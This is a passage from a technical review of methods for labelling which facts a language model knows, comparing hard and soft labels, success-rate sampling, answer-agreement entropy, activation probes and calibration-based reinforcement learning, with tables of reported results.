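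Overall agreement can be high despite this instability because weak labels are rare. In the retest, 84.7% of all labels stayed the same, but the sample deliberately overrepresented weak facts. In the full dataset, about 88% of Gemma's labels were unknown and only about 4% were weak, so around 97% of all labels would probably repeat. That is fairly reliable for a developer who wants to find questions the model should refuse, but not for someone studying partly known facts, because four in ten weak labels would change.

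Aijaz and colleagues also checked how many answers each label needs. For facts labelled unknown from eight answers, a single answer gave the same label at least 98.9% of the time in every model. For the other facts, agreement was only 57–79%, partly because a single answer is either right or wrong, so it can never produce the label "weak". Using four answers raised agreement to 88–94%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the smaller samples came from the same eight answers that produced the full labels.

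They therefore suggested asking every question once and sampling more answers only when the first is correct. For Gemma-4-12B, that would cut the labelling time from about 39 hours to 7 on a machine with eight graphics processors. The saving depends on most facts being unknown. On an easier dataset, this method would remove many partly known questions after one wrong answer, including the Toledo District question one time in three.

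### Checking labels by further training

Because a stable label can still be wrong, Gekhman and colleagues checked the labels with a different procedure. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on other facts, then tested it on questions they had already sorted with SliCK. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning. If it could now answer many of the Unknown questions, the labels must have been wrong.

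They did this with five training sets, one from each category and one with the natural mix. When they stopped training at the best point for each, the test results were:

| Category of test question | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.0–98.7% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9–69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5–14.1% |
| Unknown | 0.4–1.8% |

Longer training raised the highest accuracy on Unknown questions to 3.2%, reached by the model trained only on Unknown facts. By then, that model's overall accuracy had fallen to 25.8%.

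Accuracy follows the order of the categories, and the model could answer very few Unknown questions. But SliCK counts WeaklyKnown questions as known because the model produced the right answer at least once, even though it got about nine in ten of them wrong after fine-tuning. For a system that gives each user one greedy answer, grouping these questions with the unknown ones would make more sense.

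Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), a self-evaluation score. They showed the model each question with its reference answer, measured the probability that the model gave to the answer being true, and labelled the questions with the lowest scores unknown. When both methods labelled the same share of questions unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of those picked by P(True). SliCK was therefore better at finding questions that the model would keep getting wrong.

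The comparison was preliminary and used only one model. It also gave SliCK an advantage, because SliCK and the test after fine-tuning both measure whether a model produces an answer, while P(True) measures whether the model recognises one. P(True) needs one calculation per question, whereas SliCK needs 170 answers.

The check also misses some kinds of error. A fact may be stored in the model but never appear in its answers under either procedure, as the work on hidden knowledge suggests. A faulty reference answer or an ambiguous question will produce failures both before and after training. "Where is Benedict located?" may be an example. The reference answer is Hubbard County, in Minnesota, but several American towns have that name, and a model that knew about all of them could still fail. So low accuracy on Unknown questions is good evidence that the model won't give the reference answer,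 but weaker evidence that it lacks the fact.

### Discarding the questions in the middle

Labels near a cut are unreliable, so it seems sensible to remove them before training. An and colleagues do this with a method called GeoDe, which has four steps:

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers label each question known or unknown by whether the answer is correct.
2. They train a probe on the model's activations for these questions. If x is the list of activations, the probe calculates w·x + b, where w and b are numbers learned in training. A positive result means known and a negative one unknown.
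3. They apply the probe to the rest of the training questions and keep the quarter farthest from the dividing line, measuring the distance as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.
4. They fine-tune the model on this quarter, using the reference answer for questions on the known side and "I don't know" for the others.

The activations come either from the end of the question or from the end of the model's answer. An and colleagues score the result by reliability, which combines one F1 score for answering known questions with another for refusing unknown ones. The combination is a harmonic mean, so a model needs to do well on both. On TriviaQA, the scores were:

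| Model and position of the probe | Labels from one answer | Labels from the probe, nothing discarded | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, end of question | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, end of answer | 74.4 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, end of question | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, end of answer | 75.0 | 74.1 | 75.6 |

Replacing the ordinary labels with the probe's labels worsened the score in three of the four cases. Discarding questions improved it in all four, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. With the probe at the end of the question, GeoDe also beat one-answer labels on three other datasets, by about five points on each for Llama and by 0.5 to 2.9 points for Qwen.

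The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, mostly support the idea. An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on equally large quarters of the data at different distances from the line. With the probe at the end of the question, the model scored 77.6 when trained on the farthest quarter, 74.6 on a middle one and 73.2 on the nearest. Because the quarters were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference. However, among the tenth of questions nearest the line, the probe ranked a known question above an unknown one less than 60% of the time, when chance would be 50%. The nearest quarter may therefore have given the worst result because the probe mislabelled it, rather than because its questions are useless for training.

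With the probe at the end of the answer, all six scores for the middle quarter are identical to those for the version that discards nothing. One set may be a copying error, so the results for that position may be unreliable.

The benefit also depends heavily on how many questions are discarded. Keeping a quarter gave 77.6, but keeping half gave 75.6 and three quarters gave 75.4, barely above the 75.0 for one-answer labels. Keeping a sixteenth gave only 68.1, probably because too little data remained. An and colleagues report these comparisons on the same questions as their main results. If they also used those scores to choose the best setting, the main gain they report is somewhat too high.

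R-Tuning-01 is a useful check because it finds ambiguous questions from ten sampled answers, without a probe. It scored 76.2 on Qwen3-8B, 1.2 points more than one-answer labels. That is lower than the score for GeoDe with the probe at the end of the question, but higher than the 75.6 for the other version of GeoDe, so An and colleagues' claim that R-Tuning-01 is inferior to GeoDe holds only for the first version. Discarding ambiguous questions therefore seems to help, and a simple sampling rule achieves a good part of the gain.

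### Why SliCK found the middle most useful

Gekhman and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained PaLM 2-S on one category at a time, using 6,142 examples in each run. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown, 39.2% for WeaklyKnown and 37.5% for Unknown.

Most of the difference between the first two came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. These made up about a quarter of the test set, so they account for about 2.5 of the 3.1 points. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions hardly changed. Training on the natural mix of categories did just as well as training on MaybeKnown facts alone, at 43.5%, provided that it stopped early. With much longer training, accuracy fell to 41.8% for the natural mix but held at 43.2% for the MaybeKnown set.

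The two studies trained their models to do different things. In this SliCK experiment, the target was always the correct answer. A model that sometimes answers "Belmopan" and sometimes "Punta Gorda" is trained to answer "Punta Gorda", and examples like this evidently help it to produce other answers that it only sometimes gets right. It learns less from examples it already answers with certainty.

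In abstention training, the label decides whether a question's target is the correct answer or "I don't know". Suppose there are 300 questions like the one about Toledo District, each with a success rate of two thirds. If one sampled answer sets each label, about 200 questions will have the correct answer as their target and about 100 will have "I don't know", although the model's knowledge is the same in every case. Discarding all 300 questions removes these contradictory targets from the training data.

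The scores differ too. SliCK's experiment measured accuracy over all test questions, so a model's score rose if it learned to say "Punta Gorda" where it used to say "Belmopan". GeoDe labels each test question by one answer from the original model, and if that answer was wrong, its reliability score leaves out a later correct answer. GeoDe's results would therefore mostly not show the main benefit that Gekhman and colleagues found in partly known facts.

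The two studies may not cover the same questions. A fact is MaybeKnown if the model's greedy answer changes with the solved examples in the prompt. GeoDe discards questions that lie close to a line in the model's activations. A probe could place a question near that line because the model is unsure, or because the probe classifies that type of question poorly.

Both results can therefore be right, and neither shows that partly known questions are bad for abstention training in general. In the abstention experiment described earlier, Gekhman and colleagues kept the correct answer as the target for every fact that wasn't Unknown, including facts like the one about Toledo District. This also avoids contradictory targets and discards no facts, but they didn't compare it with training that left out the partly known facts.

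Sampling more answers per question can also remove much of the contradiction. With 30 answers per question and a threshold of 0.5, about 98% of the 300 questions like Toledo District would get the correct answer as their target. Raising the threshold to 0.67 would bring the contradiction back, because all 300 questions would then fall right at the threshold.

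## Soft labels: keeping the rate of correct answers

At a threshold of 0.9, a question that a model gets right 20 times out of 30 receives the same "unknown" label as one it never gets right. A soft label keeps the success rate of 0.67, and a boundary predictor can learn to output such a rate instead of a category.

### Predicting the probability of a correct answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict their own success rates. The researchers called the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. P(IK) depends only on the question, whereas P(True) rates a particular answer.

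Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1. Ten solved examples in the prompt kept the answers in a format that a simple text comparison could grade. Each graded answer became a separate training item. For a question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the training set contained 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output layer that produces a single number at the end of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model.

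They trained one version of their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on trivia alone. They trained another on trivia plus arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of filling in a missing word in a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. In the table, "ranking" is how often the model gave a higher P(IK) to a question it usually got right than to one it usually got wrong, where chance is 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and label. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25.

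| Test questions | Ranking, trivia only | Ranking, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86% | 87% | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 61% | 85% | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 69% | 88% | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 62% | 75% | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On trivia, the predictions were well calibrated. For example, the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions for which P(IK) was about 0.7. On unfamiliar tasks, the predictions were often too low. The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well but had a mediocre Brier score because its probabilities were inaccurate. On LAMBADA, it gave almost every question a low probability, so a threshold of 0.5 would have labelled many questions it could answer as unknown.

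Kadavath and colleagues converted each success rate to 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.5, before computing these Brier scores, so the scores don't measure how well the model predicted the rates themselves. Toledo District, with a rate of 0.67, would be labelled 1. A perfect prediction of 0.67 would then have a squared error of 0.11, while an overconfident prediction of 1 would have none.

P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different training data. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only model B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. The predictions therefore contain some information about the particular model, but the differences of 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points are small.

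Later studies extended the method to other models and tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained P(IK) classifiers on one set of science questions and found some transfer to other tasks and difficulty levels. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) used P(IK) as a baseline for models that read images, training a small classifier on the activations of a frozen model. A classifier of the same design did better when its training also included a comparison with blank images.

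### Thirty hard labels or one soft label

Kadavath and colleagues used repeated hard labels as a convenient way to approximate a soft one. With cross-entropy, the loss they used, the two are mathematically equivalent. If the label y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model predicts a probability q, the loss for one item is

−[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)].

If k of n answers are correct, the losses add up to

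−[k ln q + (n − k) ln(1 − q)] = n × −[(k/n) ln q + (1 − k/n) ln(1 − q)].

The part after "n ×" is the cross-entropy for a single item with the label k/n. The total loss for 30 hard labels is therefore 30 times the loss for one soft label equal to their average. Setting the derivative to zero gives k/q = (n − k)/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = k/n. With 20 correct answers out of 30, the losses are:

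| Prediction q | Total for 30 hard labels | One soft label of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20.8 | 0.693 |
| 0.67 | 19.1 | 0.637 |
| 0.90 | 25.1 | 0.838 |

In *KBM*, Zhang and colleagues replace the 30 copies with one item that pairs the question with 20/30. For 10,000 questions, this reduces the dataset from 300,000 items to 10,000, and each pass through the data needs about a thirtieth of the computation. Sampling and grading the answers still takes the same amount of work.

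The two forms weight questions differently when some answers are invalid. With separate copies, a question with 30 valid answers counts twice as much as one with 15. With one item per question, the two count equally unless the developer multiplies each question's loss by its number of valid answers.

Separate copies also make training noisier. Training usually averages over a batch of items before each adjustment to the model. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is q − y. At q = 0.67, each "I know" copy pushes the score up by 0.33, and each "I don't know" copy pushes it down by 0.67. These pushes cancel over all 30 copies, but a small batch may include only a few copies, whose pushes may not cancel. With a soft label of 0.67, the derivative is q − 0.67, which is zero at q = 0.67.

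Kadavath and colleagues reported that a larger batch than normal was important because their labels were noisy. Their batch had 7,680 items, equivalent to 30 copies of each of 256 questions. If every item came from a question like Toledo District, the average push would have a standard error of 0.03 in a batch of 256 and 0.005 in a batch of 7,680. Using one soft label per question removes this source of noise, but not the sampling error in a label such as 20/30.

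### Two meanings of "soft label"

Zhang and colleagues train KBM on hard labels, although they call them soft. They apply a threshold of 0.9 to the success rates before training and teach KBM to classify questions as known or unknown, so success rates of 0.67 and 0 produce the same label. "Soft" seems to mean only that the label came from repeated sampling.

P(IK) has two meanings in the literature. Kadavath and colleagues normally use it for the model's prediction of its share of correct answers, and they call the measured share the "ground truth". *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses P(IK) for the measured share itself, which it calculates from 20 samples, giving 21 possible values.

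### Choosing the threshold later

A soft label shows how far a question is from any threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, questions with rates of 0.88 and 0.92 get opposite hard labels, although the difference could easily be luck, while questions with rates of 0.88 and 0.03 get the same label. A predictor trained on the rates can learn that the question at 0.88 is much more like the one at 0.92 than the one at 0.03.

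Developers can also change the threshold, for example when wrong answers become more harmful, without relabelling the data or retraining the predictor. Cheng and colleagues got similar flexibility from hard labels, but only by repeating each training question with labels made at different thresholds.

This works only if the predictions are reasonably calibrated on the questions that users ask. If they are in the right order but uniformly too low, as the arithmetic predictions mostly were, a developer can correct them with a small set of labelled questions. Such a correction can't help much if the order is close to random.

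### Errors that remain in the rate

Grading errors make soft labels inaccurate. Suppose the model answers correctly 25 times out of 30, but the grader rejects five correct answers of "PG". The soft label is 0.67 when it should be 0.83, and the predictor will be trained on the lower number. A soft label also depends on the prompt, so a rate measured with one wording may be wrong for users who use another.

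Even an accurate rate can be ambiguous. One model might answer "Punta Gorda" half the time and "Belmopan" half the time under every prompt. Another might always answer "Punta Gorda" after one set of solved examples and always answer "Belmopan" after another. If the tester uses the two sets equally often, both models get a soft label of 0.5. But in a product with a fixed prompt, the first model will be wrong half the time, while the second will be always right or always wrong. Recording a separate rate for each prompt distinguishes them.

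A high rate can also come from guessing. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 composite numbers in that range, so a model that picked from it at random would be correct at a rate of 0.74.

### Evidence from other kinds of classification

Research on other classification problems helps show when soft labels are better, although its conditions don't always hold for knowledge labels. The result that applies most directly is about calibration. *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (Xia and Wainwright, 2024) compares two ways of turning an estimated probability into a label of 0 or 1. One applies a threshold of 0.5. The other draws the label at random, so that a probability of 0.67 gives a 1 two times in three. Xia and Wainwright show that thresholding biases the final predictions, whereas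 random drawing does not. For example, if a group of questions all have a probability of 0.67, thresholding labels them all 1, and the predictor learns 1 instead of 0.67.

Confusingly, Xia and Wainwright call the randomly drawn labels "stochastic soft labels". The separate copies used by Kadavath and colleagues are labels of this kind, because each records the result of one random answer. As an estimate of the rate of correct answers, a label from a single sampled answer is therefore noisy but unbiased. Applying a threshold to 30 answers gives a more stable label, but the estimate is biased. Xia and Wainwright add that thresholded labels may still give better accuracy when calibration isn't the goal, and they saw a small improvement of this kind in real data.

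This affects how to divide a fixed number of sampled answers among questions. Suppose a group of similar questions has an average success rate of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between questions. One answer to each of 3,000 questions estimates the group's average with a standard error of 0.009, while thirty answers to each of 100 questions give 0.031. If questions with reliable reference answers are plentiful, training works better with many questions and few answers each. Test questions need more answers each, because a tester has to know each question's own success rate to judge the prediction for it.

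Noise in soft labels can cancel out their advantage. De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, simulated points from two overlapping groups and estimated the centre of each group. Accurate soft labels, which gave the probability that a point belonged to each group, worked better than hard labels at every sample size, especially small ones. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and left the hard labels unchanged. The noisy soft labels still helped when there were few points, but the hard labels caught up at about 50 points and did better after that.

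That reversal is unlikely to apply to knowledge labels, because nobody has clean hard labels for what a model knows. The hard labels come from the same sampled answers as the soft ones. The simulated noise also differs from the noise in sampled answers. De Vries and Thierens cut off noisy labels at 0 and 1, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. A true probability of 1 becomes 0.96 on average, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. A question that a model always gets right scores 30 out of 30 if the grader makes no mistakes.

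In more realistic tests on 17 datasets without label noise, the best soft-label method beat the best hard-label methods with three of four types of classifier. De Vries and Thierens also tried discarding the most uncertain examples, but on average this never beat their standard hard-label method, and results tended to get worse as they discarded more. An and colleagues found a benefit from discarding uncertain questions, but they were training a model to choose between an answer and a refusal.

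Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, studied tasks on which people disagree, such as judging whether a message is polite. They trained small classifiers either on the majority vote or on the full distribution of human judgements. They then measured accuracy and KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the human one and grows as they differ:

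| Task | Judgements per item | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | Divergence, hard | Divergence, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but their published figures give reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, which average 20%. Soft-label training also directly minimises this divergence, so some improvement is expected. Still, it didn't reduce accuracy significantly on any task, and it helped even with fewer than seven judgements per item, close to the eight answers per question in the largest study of knowledge labels. People disagree about politeness because the question is ambiguous, whereas a model's answers can vary even when a question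 has only one right answer. But in both cases the predictor is supposed to reproduce the observed distribution.

Results about learning from a larger "teacher" network are less relevant. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* that a small network can need fewer neurons with soft labels than with hard ones when the classes are hard to separate. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a network with four hidden neurons was 95.6% accurate with soft labels and 88.8% with hard ones. The theory assumes that the teacher's probabilities always favour the correct class. Sampled success rates don't come from such a teacher, and a question with a rate of 0.5 doesn't clearly belong to either class.

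### Training directly on success rates

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained models to predict success rates measured from ten answers per item. Their method, SuffiCE, prompts the model to say whether it has enough information to answer correctly, with "A" for answering and "S" for seeking more information. It rescales the probabilities the model gives these two letters to add up to one and uses the probability of "A" as the predicted success rate, so the model doesn't have to generate a number or an answer.

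A label based on ten answers is noisy, but SuffiCE can tolerate the noise because cross-entropy is linear in the label. Averaged over many draws of ten answers, the loss equals what it would be if the label were the true rate, so the same prediction minimises both. Thresholding the labels first, for example at 0.9, would destroy this property. If the true rate is two thirds, the model gets at least nine out of ten answers right only about 10% of the time, so the thresholded labels would average 0.10 instead of 0.67.

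Li and colleagues tested four models on two sets of medical diagnoses and on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts from Wikipedia. They varied how much evidence the models saw, which for MuSiQue ranged from the question alone (closed-book answering) to all the supporting paragraphs. SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 20–60% compared with the same models' untrained predictions.

Much of this gain came from putting the predictions on the right scale. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on MuSiQue, the Brier score was 0.197 before training. Adjusting the predictions to fit the measured success rates, without changing their order, lowered it to 0.099, and SuffiCE lowered it to 0.078. SuffiCE also improved the order, raising from 75% to 83% the chance that a correct answer had a higher prediction than a wrong one.

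Li and colleagues compare predictions with the measured rates, without converting the rates to 0 or 1, so their Brier scores aren't comparable with those for P(IK). Even a perfect predictor would have an average error of p(1 − p)/10, or at most 0.025, because the measured rates are noisy. SuffiCE's scores ranged from 0.078 to 0.141, so most of the remaining error comes from the predictions. The experiments show that training on success rates works, but not how much better it is than training on hard labels, because they don't include a version trained on thresholded labels.

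A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also learned to predict the success rates of another model, Kimi K2.6, without seeing its answers. Its Brier scores were as good as or better than those of Kimi's own predictions on all three datasets. This fits the earlier evidence that much of what P(IK) measures is question difficulty.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from rewards. A reward for correct answers alone gives the model a reason to guess when it is unsure, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

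p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

This reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p. Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing answers that are more likely to be correct. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) similarly rewards a model for stating its true probability of being correct, but only after it has given an answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why RLCR uses squared error instead of a logarithmic penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model stated the right confidence. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model could score higher by being wrong on purpose.

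RLCR compares each stated confidence with the result of one answer, which is a hard label. Other methods use the success rate over all the sampled answers to the same question. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, compared these targets for confidence stated after the answer. They trained two models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and TriviaQA. "Gap" is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, calculated after grouping answers with similar confidence, and "ranking" is how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one:

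| Model and test | Gap, single result | Gap, success rate | Ranking, single result | Ranking, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.092 | 0.079 | 75% | 79% |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.029 | 0.039 | 81% | 79% |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.161 | 0.121 | 81% | 84% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.144 | 0.183 | 81% | 87% |

Finlay and colleagues argue that which target is better depends on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, it has only the question, so the success rate is the appropriate target. Afterwards, it has a particular answer, and using 0.67 as the target for both "Punta Gorda" and "Belmopan" would teach it to be equally confident in the right answer and the wrong one.

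Their method, CALIBER, therefore trains the model to give its confidence at both points, using the matching target for each. They also trained versions with the targets swapped. On TriviaQA, the 30B model's gap was 0.111 with matching targets and 0.256 with swapped ones. Matching targets also gave smaller gaps for both models on the two other question-answering sets, but the swapped version of the 7B model did slightly better on mathematics, with a gap of 0.024 instead of 0.028.

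These scores cover only the confidence stated after the answer, so they don't show how well CALIBER predicts a knowledge boundary. Finlay and colleagues tested another method that states its confidence only before the answer, and the results were poor. On mathematics, the 30B model's ranking score was 51%, almost the same as chance. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because a prediction made from the question alone can't separate right from wrong answers to that question.

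The training method may also be part of the cause. In the kind of reinforcement learning they used, the model learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same question. If every attempt gives a confidence of 0.9 and the success rate is 0.67, all the attempts get the same penalty, so nothing pushes the model to change that number. Finlay and colleagues had this problem with CALIBER, whose early predictions collapsed to a few values. They solved it by first training the early prediction separately, for 400 of the 500 training steps with the 7B model and 100 with the 30B model. Cross-entropy with a soft label avoids the problem because it compares each prediction directly with the success rate, so a prediction of 0.9 moves towards 0.67 even if every attempt gives the same number.

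## Cheaper substitutes: agreement between answers, internal activations and other models' labels

The labels described so far, hard or soft, require several sampled answers to every question and a reference answer to grade them against. Researchers have looked for substitutes in how much a model's answers agree with each other, in its internal activations, and in labels already made for another model. These can save a lot of work, but none measures quite the same thing as a success rate.

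### Agreement between answers

A model that gives the same answer every time is more likely to be right than one that keeps changing its answer, so testers can use agreement as a proxy for correctness when they have no reference answers. They avoid writing references and grading against them, but still have to sample several answers to each question.

In *KBM*, Zhang and colleagues calculate a certainty score from 30 answers. If the model gives k distinct answers, and answer i makes up a share Pᵢ of the total, the entropy is

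H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same, and reaches its maximum of log₂ k when the k answers are equally common. The certainty is

C = 1 − H / log₂ k.

If 29 of 30 answers are the same, the entropy is 0.21 out of a maximum of 1, so the certainty is 0.79. If all 30 are the same, the formula gives 0/0, so the tester has to define the certainty as 1. The table shows some possible results for Toledo District. Another method, KA2L, uses the entropy in natural logarithms without dividing it by the maximum, and the last column shows this value.

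| 30 answers | Success rate | Certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Punta Gorda | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 29 Punta Gorda, 1 Belmopan | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 20 Punta Gorda, 10 Belmopan | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 20 Punta Gorda, 10 different wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.40 |
| 15 Punta Gorda, 15 Belmopan | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 30 different answers, one of them right | 0.03 | 0 | 3.40 |
| 30 Belmopan | 0 | 1 | 0 |

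The last row shows the most serious problem. A model that always makes the same mistake gets the same certainty as one that knows the answer, and drawing more samples won't reveal the difference. Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because a model that always picks option A gets full certainty on all of them. KBM's training data includes several sets of multiple-choice exam questions.

Dividing by the maximum entropy also has odd effects. An even split between two answers scores 0, and so does a set of answers that are all different, although the model is right half the time in the first case and almost never in the second. With 20 correct answers and ten wrong ones, certainty is 0.08 if the wrong answers are identical but 0.41 if they are all different, because the extra distinct answers raise the maximum by more than they raise the entropy.

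On WebQA, a set of Chinese questions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between certainty and accuracy, which means certainty accounts for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in accuracy. That's enough to find groups of questions that a model probably can't answer, but rather weak for labelling a single question.

They used a threshold of 0.9 for both measures, which is much stricter for certainty. A question needs 27 correct answers out of 30 to pass on accuracy, but all 30 answers must agree for it to pass on certainty, since 29 matching answers score only 0.79. This probably partly explains why the predictor trained on certainty labels sent 86.5% of test questions to a search engine, compared with 67.5% for the one trained on accuracy labels.

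### Where to cut the entropy

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *KA2L*, use agreement between answers to choose questions for further training. They first group the answers by meaning, putting two together if a model predicts that each follows from the other, so "7" and "seven" count as one answer. The entropy of these groups is called semantic entropy.

One of their examples asks which country Häagen-Dazs ice cream comes from. Of ten answers, four were Poland, two were the United States (the correct answer), two were Scandinavia, and one each was Belgium and Jamaica. The semantic entropy is 1.47, compared with 0.64 for a model that answers the Toledo District question with Punta Gorda 20 times and Belmopan 10 times. KBM's certainty would be almost the same for both questions, 0.09 for the ice cream and 0.08 for Toledo District, even though the success rates are 0.2 and 0.67. Leaving out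 the division therefore keeps a useful difference between the two questions.

KA2L labels a question unknown (1) if its entropy reaches a threshold and known (0) if it doesn't. It chooses the threshold that minimizes the average squared difference between the labels and the entropies. This threshold, which Yin and colleagues call dynamic, is always about 0.5 whatever the data, because any entropy above 0.5 is closer to 1 and any entropy below 0.5 is closer to 0. With ten answers, a 9–1 split has an entropy of 0.33 and counts as known, while an 8–2 split has an entropy of 0.5004, which is almost exactly at the threshold.

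They also moved the cut by up to 0.2 in each direction and trained a probe on the resulting labels. The probe's ranking score fell by at most about three percentage points. This shows that a probe can learn labels made at any of these cuts, but it doesn't show which cut best matches what the model knows.

The training results are better evidence that the labels are informative. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5,000 Google search questions labelled known, its answers scored 32.6 for word overlap with the reference answers. Training on 5,000 labelled unknown gave 44.9, and training on both sets gave 45.2, so adding the known questions to the unknown ones barely helped. On TriviaQA, however, the labels didn't help two Qwen models, which learned equally well from either group.

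This seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues, who found that Unknown facts were the least useful for training. But KA2L's unknown group includes questions that a model answers correctly some of the time, such as the one about Toledo District. SliCK would put many of these in MaybeKnown, the category that helped most in their experiment.

In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) use neither repeated sampling nor reference answers. They calculate entropy from the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens as it writes a single response. A second model writes the questions, and reinforcement learning rewards it for changing the entropy of the responses. The entropies of more than 2,000 responses formed two peaks in a histogram. Wang and Lu placed questions with an entropy of 40 or less inside the knowledge boundary and those with 170 or more outside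 it, which left about 20% of questions in between.

These numbers are too large to describe one token. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the entropy of a single choice can't exceed 16 bits, so the values are presumably sums over the whole response. If so, a long response scores high just because of its length. The question "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" had an entropy of 27, while "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" had 206. Most chat models can answer the telemedicine question sensibly, but the answer will run to several paragraphs. The two peaks may therefore partly separate short answers from long ones. The low score for the treaty question also doesn't show that the answer was right, because Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties.

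Wang and Lu also tested entropy on three sets of human-labelled questions, including SelfAware. The average of its accuracy on answerable questions and its accuracy on unanswerable ones was 67–70%, about 4 to 8 points above the best alternative on each set. But many of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware are philosophical or speculative and invite long replies, so a measure of length might also do well.

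### Probes as a source of labels

A probe needs only one pass through the model per question and no generated answer. The idea predates the large labelling studies. In 2024, Gottesman and Geva predicted, before a model had generated a token, whether it would answer correctly. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal confidence to detect the knowledge boundary.

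The 89–95% given earlier for the probes that Aijaz and colleagues trained is their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a known fact above one the model never got right. The AUC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length or Wikipedia page popularity alone gave at most 0.60, so the probes were using more than these two clues.

The test was easier than real labelling. It left out weak facts and those with one correct answer in eight, which are the hardest to classify. Each set of 5,000 facts was also half known and half unknown, whereas the full collection is mostly unknown.

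Suppose a probe with an AUC of 0.92 labels 84% of known facts "known" and 84% of unknown facts "unknown". Out of 500 known and 500 unknown facts, it labels 420 known and 80 unknown facts "known", so 84% of its "known" labels are right. With 70 known and 930 unknown facts, which is close to Gemma-4-12B's mix in Arabic, the same probe labels 59 known and 149 unknown facts "known", so only 28% of those labels are right. Its "unknown" labels are right 99% of the time, but labelling every fact "unknown" would be right 93% of the time.

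A probe is therefore better suited to deciding where to sample than to producing final labels, as Aijaz and colleagues propose. They would run the probe on every fact, then draw four answers for each fact it predicts the model knows. They estimate this would cut the labelling time for Gemma-4-12B from 39 hours to about 3, assuming about 12% of facts would need sampling. In the example above, the probe passes 21%, which would bring the total to about 5 hours. That would still save most of the time, but the probe would miss 11 of the 70 known facts. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured the probe's accuracy on the full collection.

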